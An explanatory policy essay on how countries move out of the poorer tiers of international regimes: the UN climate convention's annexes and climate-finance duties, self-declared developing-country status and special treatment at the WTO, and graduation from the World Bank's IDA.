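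The parties approved a Kyoto target for Belarus in 2006, but too few of them ratified the amendment for it to take effect. An easier amendment procedure would have helped Belarus and Kazakhstan, at some risk of admitting countries with undemanding targets. It would not have changed the status of South Korea or Qatar, which did not ask to move.

The lists may also have hardened the division they recorded. States that share an annex meet before negotiations and defend common positions. After years of this, a proposal to move one member can look like an attack on the group, even to members it would not affect. It is hard to tell how much of this the lists caused, because rich and poor states had different interests before the annexes existed. The groups are also divided internally. At the November 2026 climate conference, some small island states and least developed countries joined the EU in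 demanding a plan to move away from fossil fuels, while others in the same two groups opposed it, according to Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*.

### The Paris Agreement and the question of who pays

The negotiators of the 2015 Paris Agreement avoided the argument about emissions by letting every state set its own target. They kept the words "developed" and "developing" but attached no list or definition. Under Article 4(4), developed countries should have absolute targets for their whole economies, and the agreement encourages developing countries to move towards them over time. This resembles a graduation rule but has no criterion, threshold or trigger. The looseness helped states join on their own terms. Turkey, for example, signed as a developing country while remaining in Annex I of the convention.

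Finance was harder to leave to each state's discretion, because a promise of money to poor countries means little unless specific states are responsible for keeping it. Article 9(1) of the Paris Agreement obliges developed countries to provide money, and Article 9(2) encourages others to do so voluntarily. The agreement does not define "developed country", so governments generally use Annex II, and the 1992 list still largely determines who has to pay.

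Developed countries had promised $100 billion a year in climate finance by 2020, and the parties had to agree on a new goal at their 2024 conference in Baku. Beforehand, several rich states tried to widen the group of contributors. Switzerland proposed including any of the ten largest emitters whose income per person exceeded $22,000 after adjusting for purchasing power, and added a second test for smaller, richer states with high cumulative emissions per person. China's income per person was close to $22,000, so the choice of threshold would determine whether the first test included China.

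The parties left the criteria out. They set a goal of at least $300 billion a year by 2035, with developed countries "taking the lead", within a wider aim of $1.3 trillion a year from all sources. They encouraged developing countries to contribute voluntarily and affirmed that contributing would not affect any country's development status. China or the United Arab Emirates can therefore pay without graduating. This may well bring in more money than a dispute about status would have, but nobody can hold a voluntary contributor to a particular amount.

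### Whether historical responsibility expires

Developing countries have a serious argument for keeping the old division. Carbon dioxide stays in the air for more than a century, so present warming depends on many decades of past emissions as well as current ones. The United States has emitted about 440 billion tonnes since 1850, nearly a quarter of the world's total, according to AP's *Experts say Trump pullout from UN climate fighting will hurt world* (2026). Growth in India or Brazil does not remove any of that. The parties also accepted in the convention's preamble that developing countries' share of emissions would grow as they met their social and development needs, so a rule that graduated countries for growing would penalise them for something the parties had expected.

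The second part of the case concerns trust. In Article 4(7) the developed countries accepted that action by developing countries would depend on their support, and developing countries maintain that this support has fallen short. They can point to the Adaptation Fund, which helps poor countries prepare for climate damage. The fund aims to raise at least $1.2 billion for 2026–2029 and received pledges of about $50 million in November 2026, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). To developing countries that hold this view, a proposal to add contributors looks like a way for the existing ones to pay less.

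However, historical responsibility changes as countries continue to emit. By some estimates, China's emissions since 1850 now exceed those of the EU's 27 members, although they remain much lower per person. In its 2021 paper, Turkey claimed negligible historical responsibility for itself but noted that such responsibilities had been "changing radically since 1992". The historical argument is a strong reason to keep the United States and Germany among those who must pay, but a much weaker reason to leave out Qatar, whose emissions per person have been very high for decades. A regime that applied this argument could set a threshold for cumulative emissions per person, which some developing countries would eventually cross.

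### Antalya and the American withdrawal

The dispute about contributors continued in November 2026 at COP31, the convention's yearly conference, in Antalya, Turkey. Developing countries wanted a two-year work programme centred on Article 9(1), which concerns only the developed countries' obligation. The parties agreed on rules for a programme through 2027–2028 covering Article 9 more broadly, including that obligation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The broader wording matters because Article 9 also contains the invitation to other countries to contribute. The Centre for Science and Environment, a think tank in Delhi, called the outcome largely procedural.

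Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that a proposed $120 billion target for adaptation remained undecided. The conference also failed to adopt its main political statement, the Antalya pact, though mainly because of disagreement over fossil fuels. The EU, the United Kingdom and several vulnerable countries rejected the final text. Chatterjee and Kung, writing for the Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, blame EU brinkmanship. The EU said it could not support a text that failed to acknowledge the role of fossil fuels in climate change.

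The United States, the country with the largest historical emissions, gave formal notice of withdrawal from the convention on 27 February 2026, and the withdrawal takes effect on 27 February 2027, according to the notification published by the United Nations (2026). Until then it remains a party and a member of both annexes. Its separate withdrawal from the Paris Agreement took effect on 27 January 2026. After February 2027, 22 states and the EU will have the Annex II duty to pay, unless another state joins the list or leaves the treaty.

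Article 25 lets any state that has been a party for three years withdraw on a year's notice, without anyone else's approval. Turkey, which has wanted to leave Annex I since the 1990s, could have left the convention far more quickly than it could change its place on the list.

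## Self-declared developing-country status at the World Trade Organization

Each of the WTO's 166 members decides for itself whether it is a developing country, and most have decided that they are. Turkey, which could not get itself removed from the climate convention's Annex I, calls itself developing at the WTO. In a March 2026 paper on WTO reform, the United States quoted a British estimate that more than 75 per cent of members have access to special and differential treatment (SDT), the easier terms that WTO agreements give to developing countries.

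### What the status is worth

The WTO's secretariat counts 157 SDT provisions. Many do little more than urge richer members to consider developing countries' interests, but some are worth money. Under the agriculture agreement, a developed country may give farmers trade-distorting support, such as a guaranteed wheat price, worth up to 5 per cent of the crop's value without counting it towards its subsidy limit. A developing country may give up to 10 per cent. On a wheat harvest worth $10 billion, those allowances are $500 million and $1 billion.

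Other provisions give developing countries more time to comply. Developed countries had to apply the agreement on intellectual property from 1996, and developing countries from 2000. Developing countries could also wait until 2005 to grant patents in fields their patent laws had not covered, and India used this delay for medicines. When the delay ended, nobody had to decide whether India had graduated, much as with the Montreal Protocol's grace periods. The farm allowance has no end date, so members can use it for as long as they keep their developing-country status.

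WTO members may declare themselves developing countries because no WTO agreement defines the term (Lenk, *China renounces special and differential treatment as a developing country*, National Board of Trade Sweden). The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), which the WTO absorbed, refers to economies with low standards of living in the early stages of development but gives no numerical thresholds. A member claims the status by invoking a provision or by asking for easier terms in a negotiation. Other members can dispute the claim, but a WTO panel would have no definition to apply.

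Although WTO members declare their own developing-country status, the UN decides which countries are least developed, and countries that give trade preferences choose who receives them. New members must also negotiate their terms of entry. China joined as a developing country in 2001 but had to accept a farm-subsidy allowance of 8.5 per cent, according to Kanth (2025) in *Trade*, a report for the Third World Network.

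The closest thing to a general graduation rule is in the Enabling Clause, which the GATT's members adopted in 1979. Under the most-favoured-nation principle, a member that cuts a tariff for one country must normally cut it for all. The clause lets rich countries cut tariffs for developing countries alone. In paragraph 7, developing countries said they would expect to "participate more fully in the framework of rights and obligations" as their economies progressed.

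That sentence states an expectation but does not oblige a country to act by any particular time. It also doesn't specify an income level or who decides whether a country has reached it, so a government whose economy has tripled in size can still reply that it has further to go. Richer members have cited the paragraph for decades, but they cannot use it to show that a particular country is late.

### The two tests with numbers

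The subsidies agreement of 1995 is more exact. It bans export subsidies, which a company receives on condition that it exports. Annex VII exempts LDCs and a list of other poor countries that includes India, Kenya and Pakistan. A listed country keeps the exemption until its gross national product (GNP) per person reaches $1,000. Other developing countries had eight years to end their export subsidies, although some small exporters later obtained extensions.

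The drafters did not say which year's dollars they meant. In 2001 ministers decided that a country would leave the list only after three consecutive years with income of at least $1,000 in 1990 dollars, and would return if its income fell back below that level. Countries leave and return at the same threshold, so there is no hysteresis in the strict sense, but the three-year wait prevents one good year from removing a country from the list.

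A second test applies to individual products. A developing country counts as competitive in a product once it has supplied at least 3.25 per cent of world trade in it for two consecutive years. If world trade in a product is worth $200 billion a year, the threshold is $6.5 billion of exports a year. The country then has two years to end its export subsidies for that product, or eight if it is in Annex VII. The country can report that it has reached the threshold, but any other member can also ask the secretariat to do the calculation, so a country cannot avoid the test by not reporting.

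The test's weak point is the agreement's definition of a product as a "section heading" of the international customs nomenclature. That system has 21 broad sections and more than 1,200 narrower headings, and the phrase could refer to either. A country might pass the test for cotton shirts and fail it for textiles as a whole, or the reverse.

### India crosses the line

India is the most prominent example of the income test in practice. In 2017 the secretariat's figures showed that India had been above the threshold in 2013, 2014 and 2015, which ended its exemption without a vote or a request from India. In March 2018 the United States brought a complaint (DS541) against several Indian programmes, including tax and duty exemptions for exporters, benefits in special economic zones, and credits that companies earned in proportion to their exports.

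India accepted that it had crossed the threshold but claimed the right to eight years to phase out the programmes. Annex VII moves a graduating country to the rules for other developing countries, which had given them eight years. India argued that the transition would be worthless to any country that graduated later if the period had already ended for everyone.

The panel rejected this in October 2019. The agreement counts the eight years from the WTO's creation on 1 January 1995, so they had run out long before India graduated. The panel found that most of the measures were prohibited subsidies and gave India between 90 and 180 days to withdraw them, depending on the programme.

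The panel's reading fits the text, but it oddly left India with no time to adjust, although India had been on the list because it was poorer than the developing countries that had received eight years. This happened because the drafters had tied the transition period to a calendar date instead of to graduation.

India appealed in November 2019. In December the WTO's Appellate Body stopped functioning because the United States had blocked the appointment of new members, so the ruling never took effect. India replaced the export credits with a tax-refund scheme in 2021, and India and the United States settled this case and five others in 2023. Graduation had been automatic in law, but enforcing it required another member to bring a case and an appeals body able to finish it.

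### The four American tests

In January 2019 the United States proposed replacing self-declaration with organisation-wide criteria, arguing that self-declaration was preventing new agreements. Members trade concessions, so when a large exporter claims the same exemptions as a small, poor country, the others gain little and offer little in return. The poorest countries also lose, because a flexibility helps them less when strong competitors have it too.

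Under the draft decision, a member would forgo SDT in current and future negotiations if it met any one of four tests:

- it belonged to the OECD or had begun to join;
- it belonged to the G20 group of large economies;
- the World Bank classed it as high-income;
- it accounted for at least 0.5 per cent of world goods trade.

The table shows how some developing members stood in early 2019.

| Member | OECD | G20 | High income | 0.5% of goods trade |
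|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Singapore | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| India | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Vietnam | No | No | No | Yes |
| Costa Rica | Joining | No | No | No |
| Saint Kitts and Nevis | No | No | Yes | No |
| Nigeria | No | No | No | No |

The first and third tests roughly follow development. The other two measure a country's weight in the world economy, so they covered India and Vietnam, where income per person was then between $2,000 and $2,500. Weight matters in a trade agreement because exempting a big exporter costs the other members more than exempting a small one. But the United States was presenting these as tests of development, and a country can trade a lot because it has many people. The income test had the opposite flaw. It covered Saint Kitts and Nevis, which has around 50,000 people and is too small to threaten other members' industries.

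The American draft made OECD membership a criterion, whereas the climate convention used fixed lists. Under the American rule, a country would lose SDT when it started to join the OECD. This would keep the tier up to date but give countries a reason not to join.

### The case for self-declaration

Kanth recounts that China, India, South Africa and Venezuela replied with a paper that had ten sponsors by March 2019, including Laos, Kenya, Cuba and Pakistan. The sponsors accused the United States of ignoring the gap between rich and developing countries. They argued that totals such as the size of an economy or its exports were misleading, and that governments should compare figures per person. In 2018 income was about $63,000 a person in the United States, $9,500 in China and $2,000 in India. The sponsors found similar gaps in poverty, energy use, numbers of researchers and support per farmer.

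They also defended SDT as a right they had gained in exchange for concessions. In the negotiations that created the WTO, developing countries accepted burdensome new rules on intellectual property and services, and SDT was part of what they received in return. Rich countries had kept exemptions of their own, including large allowances for farm subsidies. Changing who could use SDT would mean renegotiating one side of that bargain.

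The figures per person are a good argument for India's developing-country status, but not for Singapore's or Qatar's. They also provide no threshold. If any large gap with the United States made a country developing, China could double its income and still qualify. The argument from rights doesn't settle who qualifies either, since the WTO's founders gave these rights to developing countries without deciding which countries would count as developing thirty years later. But it does explain why the sponsors would not accept a new definition without getting something in exchange.

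### Four members give way

WTO members decide by consensus, so the sponsors could block the American draft. The United States pressed members one at a time. Between March 2019 and March 2020, Brazil, Singapore, South Korea and Costa Rica each announced that they would forgo SDT in current and future negotiations, but all four kept their developing-country status.

Brazil moved first, in an explicit bargain with the United States. When President Bolsonaro visited Washington in March 2019, he agreed to start giving up special and differential treatment (SDT), and President Trump backed Brazil's bid to join the OECD. Brazil's concession was immediate, but the OECD did not open accession talks with it until 2022.

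In July 2019 President Trump ordered his trade officials to seek changes to self-declaration within 90 days. If they made no substantial progress, the United States would stop treating countries as developing if it thought their claims were unjustified. His memorandum named Singapore and South Korea among others. In September Singapore announced that it would not seek developing-country treatment in future negotiations. As a rich port city with hardly any farming, it gave up little. South Korea made the same commitment on 25 October, two days after the deadline. It had used its status mainly to protect farmers, and rice growers protested, but the government also faced possible American tariffs on its cars. It stressed that existing protection would continue until a new agreement replaced it. Costa Rica followed in March 2020, during the last stage of joining the OECD.

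The United States also applied its tests where it needed nobody's consent. Under WTO rules, a government must drop a subsidy investigation when the subsidy is very small, and the limit is 2 per cent of a product's value for developing countries and 1 per cent for others. In February 2020 the United States revised its own list of who gets the higher limit, based on high income, the 0.5 per cent trade share and membership of bodies such as the G20. Countries including Brazil, India and Vietnam lost the concession. A state may declare its own tier at the WTO, but a government that has to grant the benefit may decide for itself whether the state qualifies.

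### What China gave up in 2025

On 23 September 2025 Premier Li Qiang told a meeting at the United Nations that China would not seek new special and differential treatment (SDT), such as longer deadlines or lighter obligations for developing countries, in current or future WTO negotiations.

China kept its existing status and rights. The next day one of its diplomats in Geneva said that the decision changed neither China's status as a developing country nor its rights under existing agreements, according to Xinhua's *China's decision not to seek new special treatment at WTO* (2025). In a position paper, China also kept the solutions it had already agreed with other members in current talks. The terms of its WTO accession, including the 8.5 per cent farm allowance, did not change. China declared that the decision set no precedent for any other organisation or treaty, so its place in the lower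 tier of the climate convention and the Montreal Protocol was unaffected.

China gave up little in the short term by making the pledge. It pointed out that it had claimed no SDT in talks on regulating services or on waiving patents for COVID-19 vaccines. In the negotiations on fishing subsidies, it had already offered to forgo SDT if the other members met its main concerns. Several negotiators told Kanth that the pledge might not mean much while few negotiations were taking place. The United States questioned the pledge because it was conditional and left out some provisions.

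The announcement came with no published deal, but China was in trade talks with the Trump administration, which had demanded this step in its first term. Lenk thinks China also wanted to ease Western criticism and gain credit as a constructive member while the WTO debated reform. Keeping the status let China do this while remaining in the developing-country group. Renunciation has succeeded where the four tests failed, probably because a government can keep its status, give up benefits it hardly uses, choose when to do so, and avoid agreeing that anyone else may classify it. But no WTO body supervises these pledges, and other members cannot rely on them as they could on a treaty commitment.

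### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

The American position hardened afterwards. In December 2025 the Office of the US Trade Representative wrote that WTO rules could not apply to some members and not others "in perpetuity". It accepted that least-developed countries might need some flexibility, but wanted special and differential treatment to help countries become able to follow the common rules. It also argued that development is measurable, since every member already accepts objective criteria for least-developed status. That is true, but members can agree on which countries are poorest much more easily than on when a country has stopped being poor.

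In its March 2026 paper, the United States no longer insisted on its four tests, but it proposed that whatever test members agreed on should decide eligibility for SDT in "WTO agreements or negotiations". The 2019 draft had covered only negotiations, so the new wording appears to reach existing benefits as well. The paper also proposed adding criteria for particular agreements, because in some industries the biggest producers are lower-middle-income countries that a general income test would miss. No member would accept obligations that did not also bind those producers. A member that lost SDT could still negotiate flexibilities open to all members.

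Lenk notes disagreement over how much special and differential treatment (SDT) has affected the outcomes of past negotiations. In the reform talks of December 2025, members disagreed about who should receive SDT, but none challenged SDT itself, according to EIN Presswire's *WTO Reform Week concludes with "constructive and positive exchanges" among members*.

Ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, at the end of March 2026. In *MC14 Message by United States Trade Representative Jamieson Greer*, Greer told them that objective criteria for SDT were a priority. According to Le Poidevin's *WTO talks on e-commerce duties moratorium deadlocked as reform plan nears deal*, a draft plan for further reform talks included developing countries' trade benefits among its topics and was close to agreement on the last Sunday. The meeting ended the next morning without adopting it. Japan Today's *WTO suffers fresh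 blow after trade reform push hits wall in Cameroon* describes a final deadlock, chiefly between Brazil and the United States, over customs duties on digital downloads. SDT did not cause the breakdown, and the plan would have set a timetable for discussion but no criteria.

The ministers did agree on how to apply existing special and differential treatment provisions on food safety and product standards. In July members added a decision on technology transfer to least-developed countries. The WTO's *Members consider pragmatic approaches to talks on special and differential treatment* (2026) records both decisions. Members have thus improved the benefits of the lower tier while disagreeing about which countries belong in it.

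The talks moved back to Geneva, where four ambassadors now act as facilitators, each for one part of the reform agenda. According to Kanth (2026), in *Trade*, a large majority of developing countries, including China, opposed the American and European position at a meeting on 27 July. China had given up new SDT for itself but was still defending other countries' right to it. Kanth (2026), in *WTO*, summarised the facilitators' first reports in August. In those reports, one side called SDT a "non-negotiable treaty right" and the other called self-declaration "increasingly unsustainable". Income thresholds and development indices met strong opposition.

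By October the talks had hardly advanced. The facilitator for development, Nthisana Motsete-Phillips of Botswana, had held small meetings to identify recurring themes for later discussion (WTO, 2026). Members were aiming for some result at the next ministerial conference in 2028, though *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (Trade β Blog, 2026) suggests that, realistically, they were waiting for the politics to change.

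Members held more reform meetings in November. At a separate session on 26 November, a group of developing countries and LDCs asked for simpler procedures when a member restricts imports to protect its foreign reserves, and for more flexibility for LDCs in valuing goods at customs. Many members welcomed the practical approach, but some wanted more time. The WTO's *Director-General urges members to turn engagement into results ahead of next Ministerial* (2026) reports that on 30 November the Director-General said no negotiating area had yet returned to substantive negotiations. The five members' pledges to forgo SDT apply only to new agreements, so they will have little effect until members conclude some.

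### Scheduling each duty separately

Ravi (2026), a former senior official in India's foreign ministry, thinks a separate category for emerging economies would be politically sensitive because it could split the developing countries. In *India's WTO moment is now*, he proposes instead that these economies give up some flexibilities voluntarily, with India going first. For new rules, he recommends the model of the Trade Facilitation Agreement, which members concluded in 2013 to speed goods through customs.

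Developed countries had to apply that agreement in full when it entered into force in 2017. Each developing country went through it provision by provision and put every duty into one of three categories:

- Category A covers what the country can do at once, although LDCs get an extra year.
- Category B covers what it will do after a delay of its own choosing.
- Category C covers what it will do after a delay and with outside help.

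One government might publish its customs fees immediately, allow itself three years to build a single website for import documents, and wait for a donor to equip its testing laboratory. Once it notifies the dates, they are binding. If it falls behind, it can request an extension, which is automatic for up to 18 months for a developing country and up to three years for an LDC. Other members have to consider any longer request.

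China put 94 per cent of the provisions in Category A and four in Category B, and asked for no help. It says it met the Category B duties well ahead of schedule. A poorer country could set a very different schedule under the same agreement without anyone having to decide whether the two countries belonged in the same tier.

This is still self-declaration, because a country must call itself developing to use the categories. But it now makes a declaration for each duty, with a date after which that duty is the same for everyone. The model suits customs reform, where the obstacle is usually a lack of money or skill and the country benefits from completing the reform. It would work less well for farm subsidies, which governments pay by choice, because a government that could set its own deadline for ending them would have good reason to choose a distant one.

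## Leaving the World Bank's fund for the poorest countries

The World Bank decides which countries get its easier terms, whereas a WTO member can call itself a developing country for as long as it likes. The Bank lends to governments through two arms. The International Bank for Reconstruction and Development (IBRD) borrows on financial markets and lends the money, mostly to middle-income countries, at slightly higher interest than it pays. The International Development Association (IDA) gives poorer countries grants and cheap long-term loans, funded by donor governments, repayments on old loans and some borrowing of its own. A country graduates when it loses access to IDA and has to rely on the IBRD and private lenders.

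*A Better Outcome for the Poorest*, a Center for Global Development paper (Mathiasen, Landers and Martinez, 2026), compares the terms on offer in April 2026. The grant element is the share of a loan that amounts to a gift when compared with borrowing at 5 per cent.

| Loan | Interest | Years to repay | Years before repayments of principal start | Grant element |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IDA, regular terms | 1.28% | 31 | 6 | 43% |
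| IDA, small-economy terms | 1.25% | 40 | 10 | 51% |
| IDA, terms for countries on the way out | 2.11% | 25 | 5 | 30% |
| IBRD, cheapest group | Market rate plus 0.73 to 1.43 points | 5–20 | Varies | 3.5–6% |

A country that is leaving the fund pays about $2.1 million in interest in the first year of a $100 million loan. The IBRD would charge it between $4 million and $4.7 million at the average market rate of the past five years, and would require repayment sooner.

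### Income and creditworthiness

IDA applies two tests. The first is income, with a cutoff of $1,325 in GNI per capita for the Bank's fiscal year 2026, which ended in June 2026, and $1,365 for fiscal 2027. The second is whether the country is creditworthy enough to borrow elsewhere. IDA's founding articles forbid it to lend where private finance is available on reasonable terms or the IBRD could make the loan. The World Bank's *IDA20 Mid-Term Review* (2023) defines a creditworthy country as one that could take on new foreign loans at market rates and keep up the payments for years. Bank staff consider eight factors, including political risk, public debt, the exchange rate and the health of the banks, but the Bank does not publish how it reaches its judgements.

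A country that is both poor and uncreditworthy clearly belongs in IDA. In 2023, fewer than half of the 75 eligible countries met both tests. The rest had incomes above the cutoff but stayed eligible because the Bank doubted they could manage on harder loan terms, or because they were small.

Part of the reason is that the Bank adjusts the cutoff every year for inflation but not for growth in the world economy. The cutoff fell from 17.4 per cent of world income per person in fiscal 1989, when the Bank introduced it, to 10.3 per cent in fiscal 2024. If it had kept pace with world income, it would have been $2,225 in 2024 instead of $1,315. The Bank has not raised it further because a higher cutoff would have little effect on demand for IDA money and might hurt IDA's finances. To compensate, the Bank treats the cutoff as the point where a country starts to leave IDA.

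Income figures are also less reliable than an exact dollar cutoff implies, even when governments don't manipulate them. The World Bank's *Who moves up and why* (2026) explains that Togo rose from low to lower-middle income in July 2026 mainly because a census cut its estimated population by 11.7 per cent. In 2010, Ghana's statisticians updated how they measured the economy and found it far larger than they had thought, which put the country above IDA's income limit. *No Longer Poor* (Moss and Majerowicz 2012) called Ghana's formal graduation "imminent". Ghana defaulted on its foreign debt in 2022 and is still in IDA. An income test alone would have removed it about a decade before the default.

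### The steps out

The path has three steps:

- A country that has been above the cutoff for more than two years but is not creditworthy becomes a "gap" country. It still borrows only from IDA, on harder terms.
- If the IBRD finds it creditworthy enough for some lending, it becomes a "blend" country and can borrow from both arms. The IBRD makes this assessment only when the country asks for it.
- The country then loses access to IDA and becomes IBRD-only, usually at the end of one of IDA's three-year funding rounds, which are called replenishments.

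IDA's deputies, who represent donor governments and other members, make the final decision. The Bank's staff advise them on each country's poverty, debts, institutions and exposure to shocks. No formula sets a timetable, but earlier graduates spent about two replenishments, or six years, as blend countries.

The middle step is the weakest part of the design. A government has little reason to hurry to ask for an assessment, because it is a step towards more expensive loans. Bangladesh has been above the current cutoff for about a decade and is still a gap country, although the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank already treats it as a blend country.

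Exit can also speed up the repayment of old loans. Since 1987, IDA's loan agreements have included a clause that lets IDA double a country's repayments of principal. Under the current version, IDA can do this only if the country's income has been above the cutoff for three years in a row, the IBRD considers the country creditworthy, and the loan has had five years' grace. The country can choose to pay interest instead of some or all of the increase, as long as IDA receives the same value overall.

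By late 2023 the Bank had applied the clause to 18 countries, all of which had already left IDA. The wording seems to cover some blend countries too, and not applying it to them gives them one more reason to remain blend countries.

### Small states that stay

In 1985 the Bank exempted six small island economies from the income test because they were exposed to economic shocks, had tiny home markets far from the major ones, and mostly could not borrow from the IBRD. The Bank later exempted others. Of the exempted islands, only St Kitts and Nevis has left IDA, in 1994. Dominica, Grenada, St Lucia, and St Vincent and the Grenadines have been blend countries since the late 1980s.

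The islands have meanwhile become much richer. The 17 that were exempt in 2023 were on average 345 per cent above the income cutoff that year, up from 74 per cent when they received the exemption. St Lucia's income per person is now $12,640, well above the $7,855 at which the Bank starts discussing whether a country should stop borrowing even from the IBRD.

The Bank tried to tighten the terms in 2019. An island would lose the cheapest loans after three years above the high-income line, provided its debts were judged safe. That line was then about $12,000 in income per person and is now close to $14,000. By 2023 no island had met both conditions. The Bank then proposed a reform meant partly to move small states out of IDA, using the lower income line for IBRD discussions and a wait of two years. It also proposed opening the exemption to mainland states of up to 1.5 million people. IDA agreed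 to that part, which gave Belize, Eswatini and Suriname access.

Guyana has stayed without an exemption. After finding oil, it became the first high-income country in IDA in fiscal 2024, with an income more than eleven times the cutoff. The Bank's staff suggested that Guyana could leave at the end of the current replenishment, in June 2028, if it requested a credit assessment and passed. Equatorial Guinea, which also found oil, left on an accelerated timetable in 1999.

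### What has predicted graduation

In *Moving Up the Ladder*, Bank economists Dobronogov, Knack and Wilson (2020) estimated how the probability that a country had graduated varied with its characteristics. They allowed the relationships to change after fiscal 1998, when the Bank's policy shifted. Throughout the period, richer, more creditworthy and larger countries were more likely to have graduated. In the later years, longer life expectancy, less poverty, more urban populations and stronger institutions also predicted graduation.

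This fits the Bank's account of itself as a lender that became more careful. It also suggests that the Bank's discretion has followed a pattern, which a government could use to guess where it stood. But no one can invoke that pattern as a rule, and the study does not show whether the extra caution did more good than harm.

The Bank uses a similar model for its own forecasts. In 2023 it expected countries with 9.5 per cent of IDA's population to leave by 2034. Population growth in the remaining countries would more than offset this loss.

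### India leaves and Sri Lanka returns

India had borrowed more from IDA than any other country when it graduated at the end of June 2014. Its income had passed the cutoff only about four years earlier, and roughly a fifth of its people still lived in extreme poverty. But it had borrowed from the IBRD since 1949 and had ample foreign reserves. Donors also had a motive to support its graduation, since India's share of IDA's money could then go to poorer countries.

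The obstacle to India's exit was the IBRD's limit on lending to any one country. India was already close to that limit, so the IBRD could not simply replace the IDA loans. Donors therefore agreed to exceptional transitional support of a little over $3 billion for the next three years, about two-thirds of what India had been receiving. India has not needed to return to IDA, and it is now among the IBRD's ten largest borrowers. Its exit is hard to reconcile with the treatment of Uzbekistan, where in 2023 the Bank cited a poverty rate of 25 per cent as one reason for the country to stay in IDA.

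Sri Lanka looked like a safer case. It became a blend country in fiscal 2012 and IBRD-only in fiscal 2017, when its income was about three times the cutoff, and it too received transitional support. Growth was already slowing in 2019, when a new government made large tax cuts. The pandemic then reduced tourism and the money that Sri Lankans abroad sent home. The country ran short of foreign currency for fuel and medicine, and in 2022 it stopped paying its foreign creditors.

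IDA's members endorsed Sri Lanka's return on 2 November 2022, and it took effect on 5 December. The Bank also cancelled the accelerated repayment of the country's old IDA loans. Sri Lanka's income was still $3,820 per person, well above the cutoff of $1,255. Every country that had returned earlier had been below the cutoff. The Bank argued that Sri Lanka's income would fall below its level at graduation, and compared the country with other IDA borrowers instead of using the cutoff.

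Members then asked for a general framework. In 2023 the Bank proposed keeping loss of creditworthiness as the main condition for return and using the average income of gap and blend countries, excluding small states, as a guide to relative poverty. That average was $2,226, and Sri Lanka would have been well over it. Under this guide, a country can count as poor enough to return at an income high enough to start its exit from the fund, which reverses the usual order of thresholds. This shouldn't cause much switching back and forth, because a country has to lose its creditworthiness before anyone considers its return.

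For shorter emergencies, the Bank can offer temporary access to the fund without reclassifying the country. It has done so for six countries in two decades, including Jordan and Lebanon when they took in Syrian refugees.

Sri Lanka recovered quickly. Its economy grew by 5 per cent in 2025, and in July 2026 the World Bank reclassified it as upper-middle-income, though it only just passed the threshold. It was still a gap country in IDA that month.

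### Thirteen reversals

By late 2023, 46 countries had graduated from IDA and 13 of them, or 28 per cent, had returned. Egypt, Indonesia and the Philippines later graduated a second time. That leaves 36 graduates outside IDA, although the World Bank's *International Development Association (IDA)* (2024) gives the number as 35.

Nine of the thirteen countries that returned to the fund did so between fiscal 1989 and 1994, including Nigeria, Honduras, Côte d'Ivoire and Cameroon. Only Indonesia, Papua New Guinea, Syria and Sri Lanka have returned since. Supporters of discretion can read this as evidence that the Bank learned from letting countries leave too early and became more careful.

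The record only partly supports that reading. The World Bank attributes the returns mainly to falling oil prices, devaluations, recessions and wars, along with bad policy in a few cases. Most of these countries had also managed without IDA for a long time. Egypt returned ten years after graduating, the Philippines after twelve and Indonesia after nineteen. Cameroon took its last IDA credit in fiscal 1981, according to the World Bank's *IDA Graduates*, and returned in 1994. Staying in IDA longer in the 1970s might have left these countries with less debt, but it could hardly have protected Indonesia from the Asian financial crisis of 1997. The fall in reversals after 1994 also coincided with debt relief and, in the 2000s, high commodity prices, so caution alone does not explain it.

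Sri Lanka graduated under the cautious policy, at a high income, and was back in the fund within six years, so waiting did not make graduation safe. But a strict rule based on income and access to markets would also have graduated it, probably sooner.

### What happens to aid and growth above the cutoff

Much of the loss from moving up may come before a country graduates. *The Effect of Aid on Growth* (Galiani, Knack, Xu and Zou, 2017) studied 35 countries whose incomes rose past IDA's cutoff between 1987 and 2010. The effect of aid is usually hard to measure because donors often give more to countries in trouble, which makes aid look harmful. The study avoided this problem by using the cutoff, which reduced aid to countries that were not in trouble.

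After a country crossed the fund's income threshold, aid as a share of its national income fell by about 59 per cent on average. Other donors tended to cut their aid too, rather than fill the gap. By one estimate, aid worth an extra 1 per cent of national income raised annual growth per person by about 0.35 percentage points, mainly through investment. For a country that had been receiving aid worth 5 per cent of its income, the average fall would be about 3 percentage points. That implies roughly one percentage point less growth a year, a large loss for a country whose income might be growing at 3 or 4 per cent.

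Countries often cross the line after an unusually good run, and their growth would have slowed afterwards even without the loss of aid, so the method may overstate the harm. The study still found an effect after smoothing the income figures to try to correct for this. Axel Dreher and Steffen Lohmann (2015) used the same cutoff to study regions within countries, with night-time light as a measure of growth, and found no causal effect of World Bank aid. The fall in aid is therefore better established than the damage to growth.

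The fall may also be smaller now. Mathiasen and colleagues calculate that IDA supplied 19 per cent of the external finance reaching gap countries in fiscal 2024, up from 10 per cent in 2017. For blend countries the share rose from 7 to 13 per cent.

### Whether exit should follow a rule

Mathiasen and colleagues think the Bank has become far too flexible. They count 47 of the 78 eligible countries above the fiscal 2026 cutoff. Between fiscal 2020 and 2025, gap and blend countries received 42 per cent of IDA's money, while the countries most dependent on IDA received 54 per cent. Donors' contributions have stagnated. Mathiasen and colleagues also read the Bank's country strategies for the blend countries and found that only the one for Pakistan, a blend country since before 2000, mentioned graduation. In it, the Bank predicted that Pakistan would not graduate by 2035.

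The count of 47 overstates the problem. Almost half of the 47 are small economies, which receive little of the money. Ten of the 21 larger gap and blend countries would be below the cutoff if it had kept its original share of world income up to 2024. The list still includes Kosovo, which has an income of $6,910 per person and has never been below the cutoff, and Honduras, which was last below the present cutoff in 2005.

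The paper makes three proposals. The first is a more rules-based exit, with criteria that move a gap country to blend status whether or not it asks, and a plan for each blend country to borrow more from the IBRD over time. The second is to revise the credit assessments, which the paper argues are too conservative. The third is a new IBRD loan at 3 per cent over 20 years, with a grant element of 19 per cent, to make the change of terms less abrupt. The Center for Global Development's *Priming the Pump for a Successful IDA22* puts the cost of this loan at around $1 billion a year. The IBRD's net income was a record $2.4 billion in fiscal 2025, so it could afford the loan but would have less left for other purposes.

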